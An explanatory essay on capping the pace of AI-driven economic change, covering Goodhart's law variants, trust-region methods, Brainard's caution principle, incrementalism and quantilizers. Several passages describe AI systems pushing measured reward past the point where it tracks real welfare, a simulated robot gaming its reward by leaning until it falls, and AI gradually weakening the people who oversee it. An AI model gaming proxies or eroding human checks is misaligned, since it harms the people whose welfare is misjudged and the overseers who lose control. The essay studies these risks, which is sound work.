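# Gradualism and rate limits on economic change when AI optimizes untested measures

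## What goes wrong when an economy moves beyond the conditions in which its measures were tested?

Gradualism is the policy of making a large change in small steps and checking the results of each step before taking the next. In an economy where artificial intelligence (AI) makes more and more of the decisions, it means capping how far or how fast the economy may change. Firms, investors and governments use measures such as profit, output and user engagement to make decisions. They trust these measures because, under ordinary conditions, they have risen and fallen roughly in line with how well people live. The argument for caps is that AI systems pursuing these measures much harder than people ever could may push the economy into conditions where nobody has checked that this relationship still holds.

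A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone pursues in place of the thing they care about. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives the examples of test scores for education, gross domestic product for welfare, and step counts for health.

Suppose doctors follow a few thousand office workers who walk between 3,000 and 12,000 steps a day, and find that those who walk more are healthier. The doctors have checked a proxy, step count, against the goal, health, and found that it tracks the goal under these conditions, which are called the proxy's validated range. A worker who goes from 5,000 steps to 9,000 has good reason to expect better health. A worker who goes to 60,000 has left the range, because the study included nobody who walked that much. He could also leave it without walking more. If his employer starts paying a bonus per step, some of the staff will attach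 their pedometers to their dogs, and a count of 9,000 will no longer be reliable evidence that someone walked that far. Revalidation means checking the proxy against the goal again after conditions have changed, in this case by examining people's hearts and knees at 60,000 steps, or under the bonus scheme, before relying on the old result.

Goodhart's law describes this problem in general terms. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when policymakers use it to control something. The better-known wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law* credits to Strathern (1997).

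### Extremal Goodhart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) point out in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that people have applied Goodhart's law to so many things that its meaning has blurred. They reserve "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse, and they sort these cases into four kinds from Scott Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. In regressional Goodhart, the mildest kind, selecting the top scorers also selects for luck, so they turn out slightly worse than their scores suggest. In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. In adversarial Goodhart, other people game the measure for their own ends. Limits on economic change mainly address the fourth kind, extremal Goodhart, in which optimizing a proxy pushes the world into conditions where the proxy no longer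 tracks the goal.

Garrabrant's example is basketball. Height correlates with ability at the game, so a scout who knew nothing else might want the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, who was 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m) tall. But Wadlow's height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. The correlation between height and skill among ordinary people is real, and one case like Wadlow's barely changes it, which is why good statistics from ordinary conditions offer little protection at the extremes. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, conclude that a proxy needs to be validated under the pressures it will have to guide.

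Garrabrant also has a geometric version. Each possible state of the world is a point, with the proxy on one axis and the goal on the other. The points cluster along a rising diagonal, and all of them lie inside a large circle around the origin. Someone who draws a few points at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy value will usually get a good value for the goal too. But someone who draws an enormous number will eventually find a point at the far edge of the circle along the proxy axis, where the goal is about zero. The proxy and the goal are still correlated across the points as a whole, but with that much searching, the boundary of what is possible determines which point is chosen, and that boundary need not follow the correlation.

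Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways a measure can fail outside the conditions in which it was tested. One is that people fitted the relationship between the proxy and the goal to too little data, or used too simple a model, so it holds approximately in the range they tested but becomes inaccurate elsewhere. Suppose the goal equals the proxy minus one hundredth of the proxy squared. For proxy values between 0 and 5, the second term is at most 5% of the proxy, so a sensible analyst would drop it and fit a straight line. But the goal peaks at 25 when the proxy reaches 50, and it is back to zero when the proxy reaches 100, where the straight line predicts 100.

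The other way is a change of regime, where the analyst has the relationship exactly right in the region observed but a different relationship holds beyond some threshold. For example, wind speed depends on height differently in the lowest layer of the atmosphere than above it, so a flawless model of the lower layer fails higher up. Instruments can produce the same break. A gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design tolerance will make storm damage look out of proportion to the wind.

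More data and better statistics from inside the validated range can fix a badly fitted relationship, at least in principle, but they may give no hint of a change of regime, so any defense has to include looking for one. For example, output per head may track living standards well in a country where most households live on wages. If machines came to do most of the paid work, output could keep rising while wages fell, and no amount of data from the wage economy would be enough to tell what would then happen to households.

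### How much damage to expect

Leaving the validated range can cause harm but does not guarantee it. Neth gives a small example of both possibilities, based on a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. The true value of the world is *x* + *y*, where *x* is happiness and *y* is beauty. Resources are finite, so 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> may not exceed 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. Beauty is hard to measure, so everyone maximizes *x*.

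Suppose happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*) both start at 3, giving the world a total value of 6. Some resources are unused, so *x* can rise to about 3.6 without lowering *y*, which brings the total to about 6.6. After that, every gain in happiness takes resources from beauty. When *x* reaches 4, *y* has dropped to 2 and the total is back to 6. The proxy keeps rising until *x* is about 4.25 and *y* is zero, which leaves a total of about 4.25.

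If both instead start at 2, the total is 4, so the same end point of 4.25 is a slight improvement. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much unmeasured good there was to lose. Neth thinks it plausible that the actual world is at least somewhat balanced, with a fair amount of unmeasured good. If so, maximizing a fixed proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing, though the result doesn't establish how long that takes.

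*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines what happens when only the best-scoring options are kept and the fraction kept gets smaller and smaller. The result depends on the proxy's error, which is the gap between what it measures and the goal. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, selection stays useful however strong it gets. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further selection first becomes useless and then harmful, because the top scores come increasingly from error. Some proxies therefore remain useful under very strong optimization, but identifying them requires knowledge of rare, extreme cases, about which ordinary experience provides the least evidence.

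### An economy that gets what it measures

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the best-known version of the economic scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019). Some goals, such as reducing the number of reported crimes, are easier to measure over short periods than others, such as preventing crime. Trial and error works well for measurable goals, and machine learning makes it much more powerful, so society gets better at meeting those goals while its other aims fall behind. Companies pursue profit as a proxy for value to consumers, but eventually much of the profit comes from manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. For a while, people notice such failures, improve the proxies and add restrictions. Then the system becomes too complicated for unaided human judgment, the repairs are also left to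 trial and error against some measurable target, and millions of optimizers work against attempts at reform. People do get richer for a time, and there may be no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Some states may slow down, but Christiano expects them to fall behind.

Christiano offers no measurements to support this scenario. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* summarizes it as goals optimized well past the point where they correlated with what people want, which is extremal Goodhart on the scale of a society, and then doubts that it is likely enough to be worth worrying about. Its likelihood depends heavily on whether AI helps more with measurable goals than with other goals. If AI systems also made people much better at noticing failed proxies and designing new ones, people might replace proxies as quickly as the old ones failed, which would prevent the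 outcome Christiano describes.

### Limits on distance and limits on speed

David Manheim, Garrabrant's co-author, summarized the proposed defense in a follow-up post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, as "don't jump down the optimization slope too quickly before double checking externally". He added that this applies especially when moving out of sample, meaning outside the validated range. The check must be external because, in Neth's example, the proxy looks better at every step, so anyone who watches only the proxy will see nothing wrong. Manheim thought that being careful was less effective against causal mistakes.

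His line combines two distinct kinds of restraint. A distance limit caps how far from tested conditions an actor may go. Garrabrant's own remedy for extremal Goodhart is a distance limit, under which the actor chooses an option that scores high on the proxy but is not so extreme that it belongs to a drastically different domain from the one where people learned the proxy. Quantilizers, decision rules that pick at random from the best-scoring part of a trusted set of options, are a related formal approach. A rate limit caps how much may change in a given time, however far the change eventually goes.

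A distance limit of 12,000 steps a day lets our office worker go from 3,000 to 12,000 overnight, but never further. A rate limit that lets him add 500 steps to his daily count each month makes the same increase take a year and a half, but he can keep going, and two years later he could be at 24,000, far outside anything the doctors studied. Without revalidation, a rate limit only postpones the arrival in untested conditions, while a distance limit permanently rules out everything beyond the old range, including any improvements. To follow Manheim's advice, the actor must move a little beyond the tested range, then pause while someone checks whether the proxy still agrees with the goal. The boundary moves only if it does.

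The speed of economic change matters relative to the speed of checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that when the range of things an AI agent can optimize expands faster than human oversight, the agent can push up the measured reward while the underlying reality deteriorates. Sienicki and Sienicki express the same concern as a gap, *G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*), between what AI systems can do at time *t* and what people and institutions can understand, monitor and interrupt. They add that neither term has an agreed scale, and that a gap which has stopped widening may already be unsafe. Slowing down to the pace of oversight therefore does not help much if the economy is already well outside the range that anyone has checked.

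### What there is to slow

"Slowing AI down" can mean slowing the development of more capable systems, their deployment in products and workplaces, or the economic change that follows. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. A review of their work in the online law journal Jotwell gives a legal example, in which building the next large language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool en masse is diffusion. Different obstacles hold back each stage. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan cites self-driving cars, which took decades because the systems had to learn on real roads, and factories, which had to reorganize before they benefited much from electricity.

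Because the obstacles differ, a limit on one stage need not limit the others. If a government froze AI development, law firms could still spend the next ten years adopting existing tools, and legal work might change radically. If it restricted deployment but not development, laboratories would build up a stock of more capable systems, and the economy could undergo a large, sudden change when the restriction ended. A cap on economic change itself, such as a limit on the share of staff a firm may replace with software in one year, would restrict neither research nor product launches.

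Whether to limit AI development or deployment depends on where the harm arises. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so policymakers can worry less about how fast capabilities grow. Christiano's scenario also assumes broad deployment, but he thinks that with fast enough progress, much the same failures would occur inside a single AI laboratory, where rules about products and workplaces would not apply. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right about the narrower problem of economic measures that stop working, because a model doesn't move the economy outside the range in which those measures were tested until people use it. But development determines how far the economy could then move, and how long anyone would have to check the measures along the way.

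## Why would smaller steps help, and when do they fail?

People who write optimization software have followed a version of Manheim's advice for decades. They often need the highest or lowest point of a function too complicated to solve directly, so they use a simpler approximation, called the model, which is accurate near the current position and gets worse further away. The trust-region method is a procedure for deciding how far to rely on the model. Rieussec and Bastin (2026), in *Structural conditions on trust-region radius updates. Part I*, trace it to work by Levenberg and Marquardt and set out its basic form.

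An engineer using the method starts at some point and chooses a radius, the distance within which she is willing to trust the model. She picks a step within that radius that the model predicts will bring a good improvement. She then computes the real function at the new point and divides the actual improvement by the predicted one. If the ratio is close to 1, the model predicted well, so she moves to the new point, builds a new model there and perhaps widens the radius. If the ratio is near zero or negative, she stays where she was, shrinks the radius and tries a shorter step. Under the rule in *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025), she doubles the radius when the ratio is above 0.75 and the step reached the edge of the trusted region, and cuts it to a quarter when the ratio is below 0.25. A maximum radius limits the size of her steps even after many accurate predictions.

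In an economy, the radius corresponds to a distance limit, and computing the ratio corresponds to revalidation. One could use a quantilizer in the same way, checking the results of each draw before making the next.

### A worked example

Let *x* be the distance an economy has moved from its starting conditions. The proxy is *P*(*x*) = *x*, which counts every unit of movement as a unit of gain. True welfare is *W*(*x*) = *x* − 0.05*x*<sup>2</sup>. The two are nearly equal when *x* is small, but welfare peaks at 5 when *x* is 10 and falls back to zero when *x* reaches 20. A checker lets the economy move 2 units at a time, measures welfare after each move, and stops when the actual gain is less than a quarter of the gain the proxy predicted.

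| Move | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Ratio | Welfare after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| 4 to 6 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.2 |
| 6 to 8 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| 8 to 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

She stops at 10, where welfare happens to peak. With shorter steps she would stop somewhat earlier, but still with most of the possible gain. An unchecked optimizer that goes to 30 has a proxy value of 30 and a welfare of −15. The checker only needed a way to measure welfare at each stop, not the formula for it. She could also see the problem early from the ratio. When she reached 8, welfare was still rising, but the proxy already overstated the gain more than threefold.

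The steps don't have to stay small. Suppose she instead follows the textbook rule and accepts any step with a ratio above 0.1. She moves to 2, doubles her radius, and moves to 6 and then to 10. That last step has a ratio of only 0.2, so she cuts the radius to 1, tries 11, finds welfare lower there and stays at 10. She reaches 10 in three moves instead of five.

The analogy is weaker because economies differ from software. The engineer computes the function at the new point before deciding whether to move there, so rejecting a step takes little computing time. In an economy, people usually have to make the move before anyone can measure the result, and rejecting it means undoing it, for example by rehiring staff or reopening offices. The engineer also builds a new model at each point she reaches, and Rieussec and Bastin assume that the model matches the true function's value and slope there.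 The checker in the example keeps her old proxy, which still has a slope of 1 at 8, where the true slope of welfare is 0.2. She knows enough to stop soon, but a repaired proxy would also help her decide where to go instead.

When many quantities change at once, following a bad proxy can lower welfare from the start. Then no step is short enough to improve welfare, and the checker can only make no change or find a better proxy.

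Even in software the guarantees are modest. Under Rieussec and Bastin's assumptions, the engineer eventually reaches a point where the slope is zero, but this may be a low peak with a much higher one elsewhere. In the worst case, getting ten times closer to a zero slope can take a hundred times as many steps. She also has to require each step to deliver some minimum share of the improvement she expected. If she accepts any improvement, however small, the guarantee weakens. Rieussec and Bastin mention an example in which the method cycles forever among three points, two of which don't have zero slope.

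### Brainard's argument for a smaller move

A different argument for caution applies even when the model is right on average. The economist William Brainard, in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967), considered a policymaker who does not know exactly how strongly her policy works. She wants an outcome *y*\* and chooses a policy of size *u*, which produces the outcome *bu*. Her best estimate of the effect *b* is *b̄*, with variance *σ*<sup>2</sup>. If she wants to minimize the expected square of her miss, she has to minimize

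*E*[(*bu* − *y*\*)<sup>2</sup>] = (*b̄u* − *y*\*)<sup>2</sup> + *σ*<sup>2</sup>*u*<sup>2</sup>.

The first term is how far off target she expects to be on average. The second is the spread of possible results, and it grows with the square of the policy. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2*b̄*(*b̄u* − *y*\*) + 2*σ*<sup>2</sup>*u* = 0, and so

*u* = *b̄y*\*/(*b̄*<sup>2</sup> + *σ*<sup>2</sup>).

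Suppose the target is 10 and she expects each unit of policy to produce one unit of outcome. If she were certain of this, she would choose *u* = 10. If the standard deviation of the effect is 0.5, the best choice is 10/1.25 = 8. She expects to fall short by 2, but her expected loss is 4 + 16 = 20, compared with 25 if she had chosen 10. If the standard deviation is 1, she should go only halfway.

Uncertainty justifies smaller steps only if it is about what the policy does. Uncertainty about the state of the economy does not change the best move if it is unrelated to the policy's effect, a result economists credit to Henri Theil.

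Central bankers like this principle. The Banque de France illustrates it with a remark by Jerome Powell, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, that someone unsure how strong a medicine is should start with a somewhat smaller dose. Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, said in 2019 that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps". Powell's version is closer to Brainard's result, which recommends one smaller move and doesn't cover further steps or learning from them. Learning is easy to add, though. If the policymaker sees the first dose's effect and her standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.2, her best total dose rises from 8 to about 9.6.

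Brainard's formula also works only if someone knows what happens when *u* is zero. It favors whichever option has the best-understood effects, so a government unsure what a cap on automation would do could use the formula to argue for a weaker cap. Gradualists therefore need a separate reason to think that slow change is the better-understood option. They usually have one, since the validated range is the region people have checked. But this reason is weaker if the economy is already changing quickly and "doing nothing" means letting that change continue.

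Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, survey cases in which uncertainty makes a stronger move better. In one case, already described in Brainard's paper, the policy's effect is correlated with other disturbances to the economy in such a way that a bigger policy partly cancels them. Take the example with a target of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the policy's effect, and add a disturbance with mean zero, a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of −0.6 with that effect. The best policy is then 10.4, slightly more than under certainty.

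Later exceptions mostly involve problems that get worse if left alone. Söderström showed in 2002 that a central bank unsure how persistent inflation is may do better by reacting strongly. Several economists reached similar conclusions by assuming that the bank prepares for the worst case, although Barlevy argued in 2011 that the worst-case method matters less than the situations people apply it to. Acharya and colleagues found in 2019 that when unemployed people lose their skills, a slow response to a downturn can leave the economy in a slump from which it recovers slowly or not at all.

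Dupraz and colleagues add a case in which caution backfires. A central bank sees a shock coming that calls for a one-point change in interest rates, but it is uncertain enough to want to make only half the change. If the shock surprises firms and households, the bank makes the half-point change and accepts that inflation will miss its target by half a point. If they also see the shock coming, they expect a timid response, and their expectations push inflation further off target. The bank then ends up making the full one-point change, and inflation misses by a whole point. An announced cap on automation could backfire similarly if firms hurried to replace their staff before it took effect.

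Brainard's result supports caution about moves whose effects are poorly understood, as long as waiting doesn't make the problem worse and other people don't react to the caution. Many deployments of AI probably meet the first condition. The second is less certain, because firms follow regulation closely.

### Piecemeal engineering and muddling through

The philosopher Karl Popper made the political case for small steps in the 1940s, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* and the essays that became *The Poverty of Historicism*. He contrasted piecemeal social engineering with utopian engineering, which rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint. The piecemeal engineer reforms one institution at a time, such as health insurance, and compares the expected results with the actual ones. When everything changes at once, Popper argued, nobody can tell which change caused which result. He also thought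 that people in charge of a grand reconstruction would have to ignore many complaints and would therefore miss much of the evidence of their mistakes.

Popper's steps are small in scope, meaning that few things change at once, while a trust region limits how far each step goes. If every industry in a country handed 1% of its decisions to AI in the same month, the economy would move only a short distance, but so many things would change at once that it would be very hard to work out why if welfare then fell.

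In his 1959 article *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom wrote that officials consider a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, try one, and come back to the problem later. They rarely rank all their values and compare every option. In a passage quoted by the military procurement blog Acquisition Talk in *DoD should control R&D programs incrementally, not through lifecycle controls predicted up-front* (2020), he explains why this avoids lasting mistakes. The policymaker knows from earlier steps what similar steps are likely to do. She doesn't need to predict the results of a big jump, because she never expects one policy to settle the matter. Each new step tests her last prediction, and she can often correct an error fairly quickly. The blog post applies this to American weapons research, where officials must estimate a program's costs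 over its whole life before it starts, and so must guess at future technologies and threats.

Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, found that Lindblom's strategy had almost disappeared as a single, coherent way of making decisions, although the article proposing it had more than 8,000 citations. The strategy's parts, especially searching near the current position and adapting repeatedly, were widely used in computer science and operations research. Bendor noticed that people in those fields often combined these parts with optimization, which Lindblom associated with the approach he was criticizing. In the trust-region method, for example, the engineer looks for a very good step, but only inside a small region.

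Yehezkel Dror replied to Lindblom in 1964 that muddling through suits only fairly stable conditions. In his view, small changes are enough when present policies are broadly satisfactory, problems stay much the same over time, and so do the means of dealing with them. Otherwise, he argued, incrementalism gives officials an excuse for inertia. An economy in which AI was rapidly taking over decisions would fail at least the last two conditions. People could then learn little from past steps about the next one, so Lindblom's first reason would be much weaker.

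But Dror's objection applies at least as strongly to big jumps, because if experience is a poor guide to a small step, it is a worse guide to a large one. In unfamiliar conditions, Lindblom's case still has two parts left: each step tests a prediction, and errors can be corrected early. The second is also open to dispute. *Assessing incrementalism*, a review written about fifty years after Lindblom's article, gives his theory only qualified support, partly because of research on path dependence. Early choices make some later choices much harder, so a series of steps that each look reversible may be very difficult to reverse as a whole. For example, a firm that stops training junior accountants can start again next year, but if it waits fifteen years, there may be no senior accountants left to teach them.

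Robert Goodin argues in *Political Theory and Public Policy* that trial and error needs theory, and he devotes a chapter to overcoming "the errors of incrementalism". The worked example supports him. After three steps the checker has ratios of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. If she has good reason to think that welfare follows a smooth curve of this kind, she can extend the line and work out, while still at 6, that the peak is at 10. Without a theory, she can't predict the next ratio. Only theory could lead her to suspect a danger that has not shown up in any of her trials. Lustick (1980), in *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*, similarly treats incrementalism as more useful in some conditions than in others.

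### Thresholds

Suppose welfare in the worked example drops by 20 as soon as *x* passes 9. The checker's ratios on the way to 8 are the same as before. She takes one more step, to 10, where welfare is −15, as bad as the unchecked optimizer's result at 30 in the original example. Shorter steps would not have warned her of the drop. With steps of a tenth of a unit, her rule would happen to stop her at 7.6, but only because the ordinary gains have become small by then. If the drop were at 7, her ratios would be acceptable all the way up to it, and she would step past it.

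Manheim and Garrabrant described this change of regime, and mathematicians have the same difficulty with it. The worst-case bounds in Rieussec and Bastin's paper assume that the function's slope cannot change too abruptly. They report from earlier work that, without this assumption, no finite number of test points can guarantee that the engineer is close to a flat spot. The assumption may fail in an economy. A bank can lose deposits slowly for months without great harm, then lose most of the rest in two days once enough customers expect the others to leave.

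The best defense of small steps here is that they limit how far anyone goes past the cliff and make the cause easier to find. The checker knows that something happened between 8 and 10. If she can return to 8, the harm is limited to one bad period, and everybody now knows roughly where the cliff is. The unchecked optimizer at 30 has a welfare of −35 and must search thirty units of change for the cause. Some systems also recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point, which a checker could watch for, but others give no such sign.

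The benefits of small steps depend on being able to undo them. If crossing a threshold does permanent damage, small steps only delay the damage, and the checker needs a way to find the threshold before the whole economy reaches it, such as a theory or a trial in one town. An irreversible step also destroys option value, which is a reason to require stronger evidence for it than for a reversible step.

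### Late effects

Suppose that in the original example, without the cliff, each step takes full effect on welfare only after three more steps. The checker is still waiting for a ratio below a quarter. The step from 8 to 10 has a ratio of 0.1, but by the time she learns this, she has already moved through 12 and 14 to 16. Measured welfare is then 5, its highest level so far. Even if she moves no further, it will fall to 3.2 over the next three periods.

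Smaller steps don't help with this problem if she also takes them more often. With steps of 1 at twice the pace, she still covers 6 units before she learns the results. The overshoot is her speed multiplied by the delay, so she has to slow down or wait. A rate limit therefore helps in a way that a small step size alone cannot. If effects take three years to appear and she moves once every three years, she sees the result of each step before taking the next.

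Manheim warns in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that perverse effects may become obvious only after long delays, and alludes to China's campaign against birds that ate crops. Sparrows eat grain, so a count of dead sparrows looks like a reasonable proxy for a larger harvest. But they also eat insects, and the damage came later, when the insects multiplied. Anyone who measured grain losses to birds soon after the campaign began would have reported a success.

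Waiting for full results before every step works when the results take a few years. If they take a generation, as the effects of AI tutors on how children turn out as adults may, waiting would be close to a ban. The practical alternative is to use early indicators, such as how well twelve-year-olds reason without the tutor. These are also proxies, so someone has to check that they still predict the later results under the new conditions.

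### Baselines that shift

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly pointed out in 1995 that each generation of researchers tended to treat the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal. Every generation saw a modest decline, and hardly anyone noticed how large the total decline was.

Small steps can make this worse. Suppose surveys in the worked example cannot detect a change in welfare of less than 1 point, and the checker stops only if welfare has detectably fallen since the previous step. With steps of half a unit, the economy can go from 0 to 30 without triggering a stop. Even the last step, from 29.5 to 30, lowers welfare by only 0.99. After sixty steps that all pass the check, her welfare is −15, the same as under the unchecked optimizer.

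If she instead demanded proof of a gain before each step, she would never leave zero, because the first half-unit improves welfare by only 0.49, which is too little to detect. With steps of 2, she could detect the gains on the way to 6, and she would stop once the next step produced no detectable gain, with welfare somewhere between 4.2 and its peak of 5. Steps have to be short enough to be safe and long enough for their effects to be measured, and in a noisy economy the range of sizes that meet both conditions may be narrow.

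Good records remove most of the problem. If the checker compares each result with the best past reading, not just the last one, she detects the fall at about 14.5, where welfare is still close to 4. She could also exclude some places from the change as a control group, to separate its effects from those of other events in the same years.

Records help less when people's standards change along with their circumstances. Lindblom thought that what people want keeps changing as they reconsider it, and he considered this a normal part of policymaking. Someone who has never had a job may sincerely rate life without one as fine. His view may wisely correct an old prejudice about work, or he may not know what he is missing. Old survey data can show that the standard changed, but not which standard is right.

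### Change that weakens the checkers

In all these examples the checker stays the same while the economy changes around her. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could change her too. They think economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labor and thought. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to paying for labor. If machines do the work, less money flows to workers, and consumers have less influence over what firms produce. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens represented. People may also stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, which would make it harder for them to judge the machines' work.

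These losses can reinforce each other. Voters might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on influencing the state. No single step needs to be large, and output may grow quickly throughout, so the economy may look healthy by the usual measures.

A small change to the worked example reproduces the effect. Suppose the checker's reading of welfare comes entirely from people at the start, but one twentieth of its weight shifts to the proxy with every unit of movement. At 10, the reading is half real welfare and half proxy:

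*R*(*x*) = (1 − *x*/20)*W*(*x*) + (*x*/20)*P*(*x*).

This reading never falls. With steps of 2, the ratio of measured to predicted gain falls from 0.91 to 0.67 at 8, then begins to rise, and it exceeds 1 on the step from 14 to 16. When the economy reaches 20, the reading is 20 and actual welfare is zero. A slower pace would not help, because the reading depends on how far the economy has moved, not how long it took.

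Kulveit and colleagues support their case mainly with reasoning about incentives. The national statistics they used show a stable labor share, so the process had not gone far by that measure. They may also overstate how much people's influence depends on their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid of them. But pensioners live in societies where most other adults work and pay taxes, so their influence is weak evidence about a country where almost nobody does.

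A gradualist's best answer is to monitor the strength of the checkers too, by tracking labor's share of income, households' share of spending, and how often a regulator or court reverses a machine's decision. In the example, a rule to stop when people's weight in the reading falls to three quarters would halt the economy at 5, with welfare at 3.75 out of a possible 5. That gives up a quarter of the possible gain, but the people who decide whether to go further keep most of their influence. The rule has to be in place early, because later there may be nobody both willing and able to enforce it. Even so, Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

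### The speed condition

Late effects make it possible to put a number on a rate limit. Let *s* be the largest step that is safe to take before checking again, as a fraction of the economy's present size, and let *T* be the number of years a check takes. The economy must not grow by more than *s* in *T* years, so its yearly growth rate *g* has to satisfy

*g* ≤ (1 + *s*)<sup>1/*T*</sup> − 1.

If an economy can safely grow by 20% between checks and each check takes five years, the limit is about 3.7% a year. An economy growing at 3% a year stays within that limit because it takes a little over six years to grow by 20%. One that doubles every year grows by 20% in about three months. By the end of the first five-year check, it is 32 times its original size, which is equivalent to about nineteen successive 20% steps.

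Nobody has established that 20% growth is safe, and growth is a crude measure of how much an economy has changed. An economy could grow by 20% by producing more of the same goods in the same way, or it could show no growth while software replaced half its managers. A better version of the condition would limit the changes most likely to make a particular proxy unreliable, such as a rise in the share of hiring decisions made without a person.

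In any version, learning has to keep pace with change, and Dupraz and colleagues make the same point about central banks. AI may well speed up the learning. It could analyze surveys in minutes and run many more trials at once, and if a check took one year instead of five, the limit would rise from 3.7% to 20%. But part of a check is waiting for effects to appear. If four of the five years are waiting and one is analysis, eliminating the analysis time raises the limit only to about 4.7%.

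## What does quantilization guarantee, and what would its institutional version look like?

Small steps protect an economy only if someone notices when the proxy stops working. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a distance limit that gives some protection even when nobody can tell bad options from good ones.

Suppose an airline's pricing manager wants to use a quantilizer. He needs a base distribution, which is a trusted set of options with their usual frequencies, such as experienced managers' past pricing decisions. He ranks these options by the proxy, say profit, and keeps the best-scoring ones until they make up a fraction *q* of the base distribution. Then he picks one of them at random, weighted by their usual frequencies. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human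 and a maximizer. If *q* is 1, he is copying the experienced managers. As *q* shrinks toward zero, he comes closer to always taking the top-scoring option.

### The bound

Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of option *a* in the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. An option that misses the cut has *Q*(*a*) = 0. The options that make the cut have a combined probability of *q* in the base distribution, so dividing each one's probability by *q* makes them add up to 1, and *Q*(*a*) = *D*(*a*)/*q*. (If an option lies right on the cutoff, only part of it counts, and its probability is lower.) So no option becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. If *h*(*a*) is the harm that an option does, and harm is never negative, then

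Σ *Q*(*a*)*h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*h*(*a*).

Expected harm is at most 1/*q* times its base level. If 1 in 10,000 ordinary pricing decisions is disastrous and *q* is 0.1, the manager's risk is at most 1 in 1,000. A maximizer would choose the disastrous option every time if that option had the highest score. The bound holds even if the manager doesn't know which option is disastrous or what kind of disaster to look for.

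Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same cap on harm gets a better expected score. If no option may become more than 1/*q* times as likely, a quantilizer gets the highest expected score by raising the probability of the best-scoring option to that limit, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

A smaller *q* raises the expected proxy score but also raises the limit on hidden harm. Suppose the base options have proxy scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the average option does 1 point of harm that the proxy misses. The best fraction *q* has an average score of 100 − 50*q* and an average hidden harm of at most 1/*q* points, so its average true value is at least 100 − 50*q* − 1/*q*. Copying the base (*q* = 1) gives 49. This lower bound peaks at about 86, when *q* is about 0.14, and is slightly below zero at *q* = 0.01.

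All this assumes that the proxy can badly overstate an option's value but not badly understate it. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that if hidden benefits and hidden harms can both be unlimited, only copying the base has any guarantee. Ordinary behavior might look acceptable on average because a few enormous unmeasured benefits offset some enormous harms, and a quantilizer could discard the benefits and keep the harms.

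Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games, using between 380 and 3,835 recorded human attempts at each. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and an ordinary learning algorithm taught it to lean until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the full optimizer in all three games. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did much better at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games, including video pinball, the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied.

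### Ten cautious steps

The bound is relative to the base, so it matters a great deal whether the base stays put.

Suppose that every year the firms in an industry keep the more profitable half of their practices and treat those as the new baseline. No practice becomes more than twice as common in a year, but after ten years only the most profitable 1/1,024 of the original practices remain, because (1/2)<sup>10</sup> = 1/1,024. Without revalidation along the way, the firms end up with exactly the mix that a single quantilizer with *q* = 1/1,024 would have given them on the first day. The bound on the risk of disaster has risen from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10, and after fourteen years it exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the risk.

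If inspectors find and remove half of the disastrous practices each year, they cancel out the doubling, and the risk stays at about 1 in 10,000. But if their method misses the same practices every year, inspection halves the risk only once, and after ten years the bound is still about 1 in 20.

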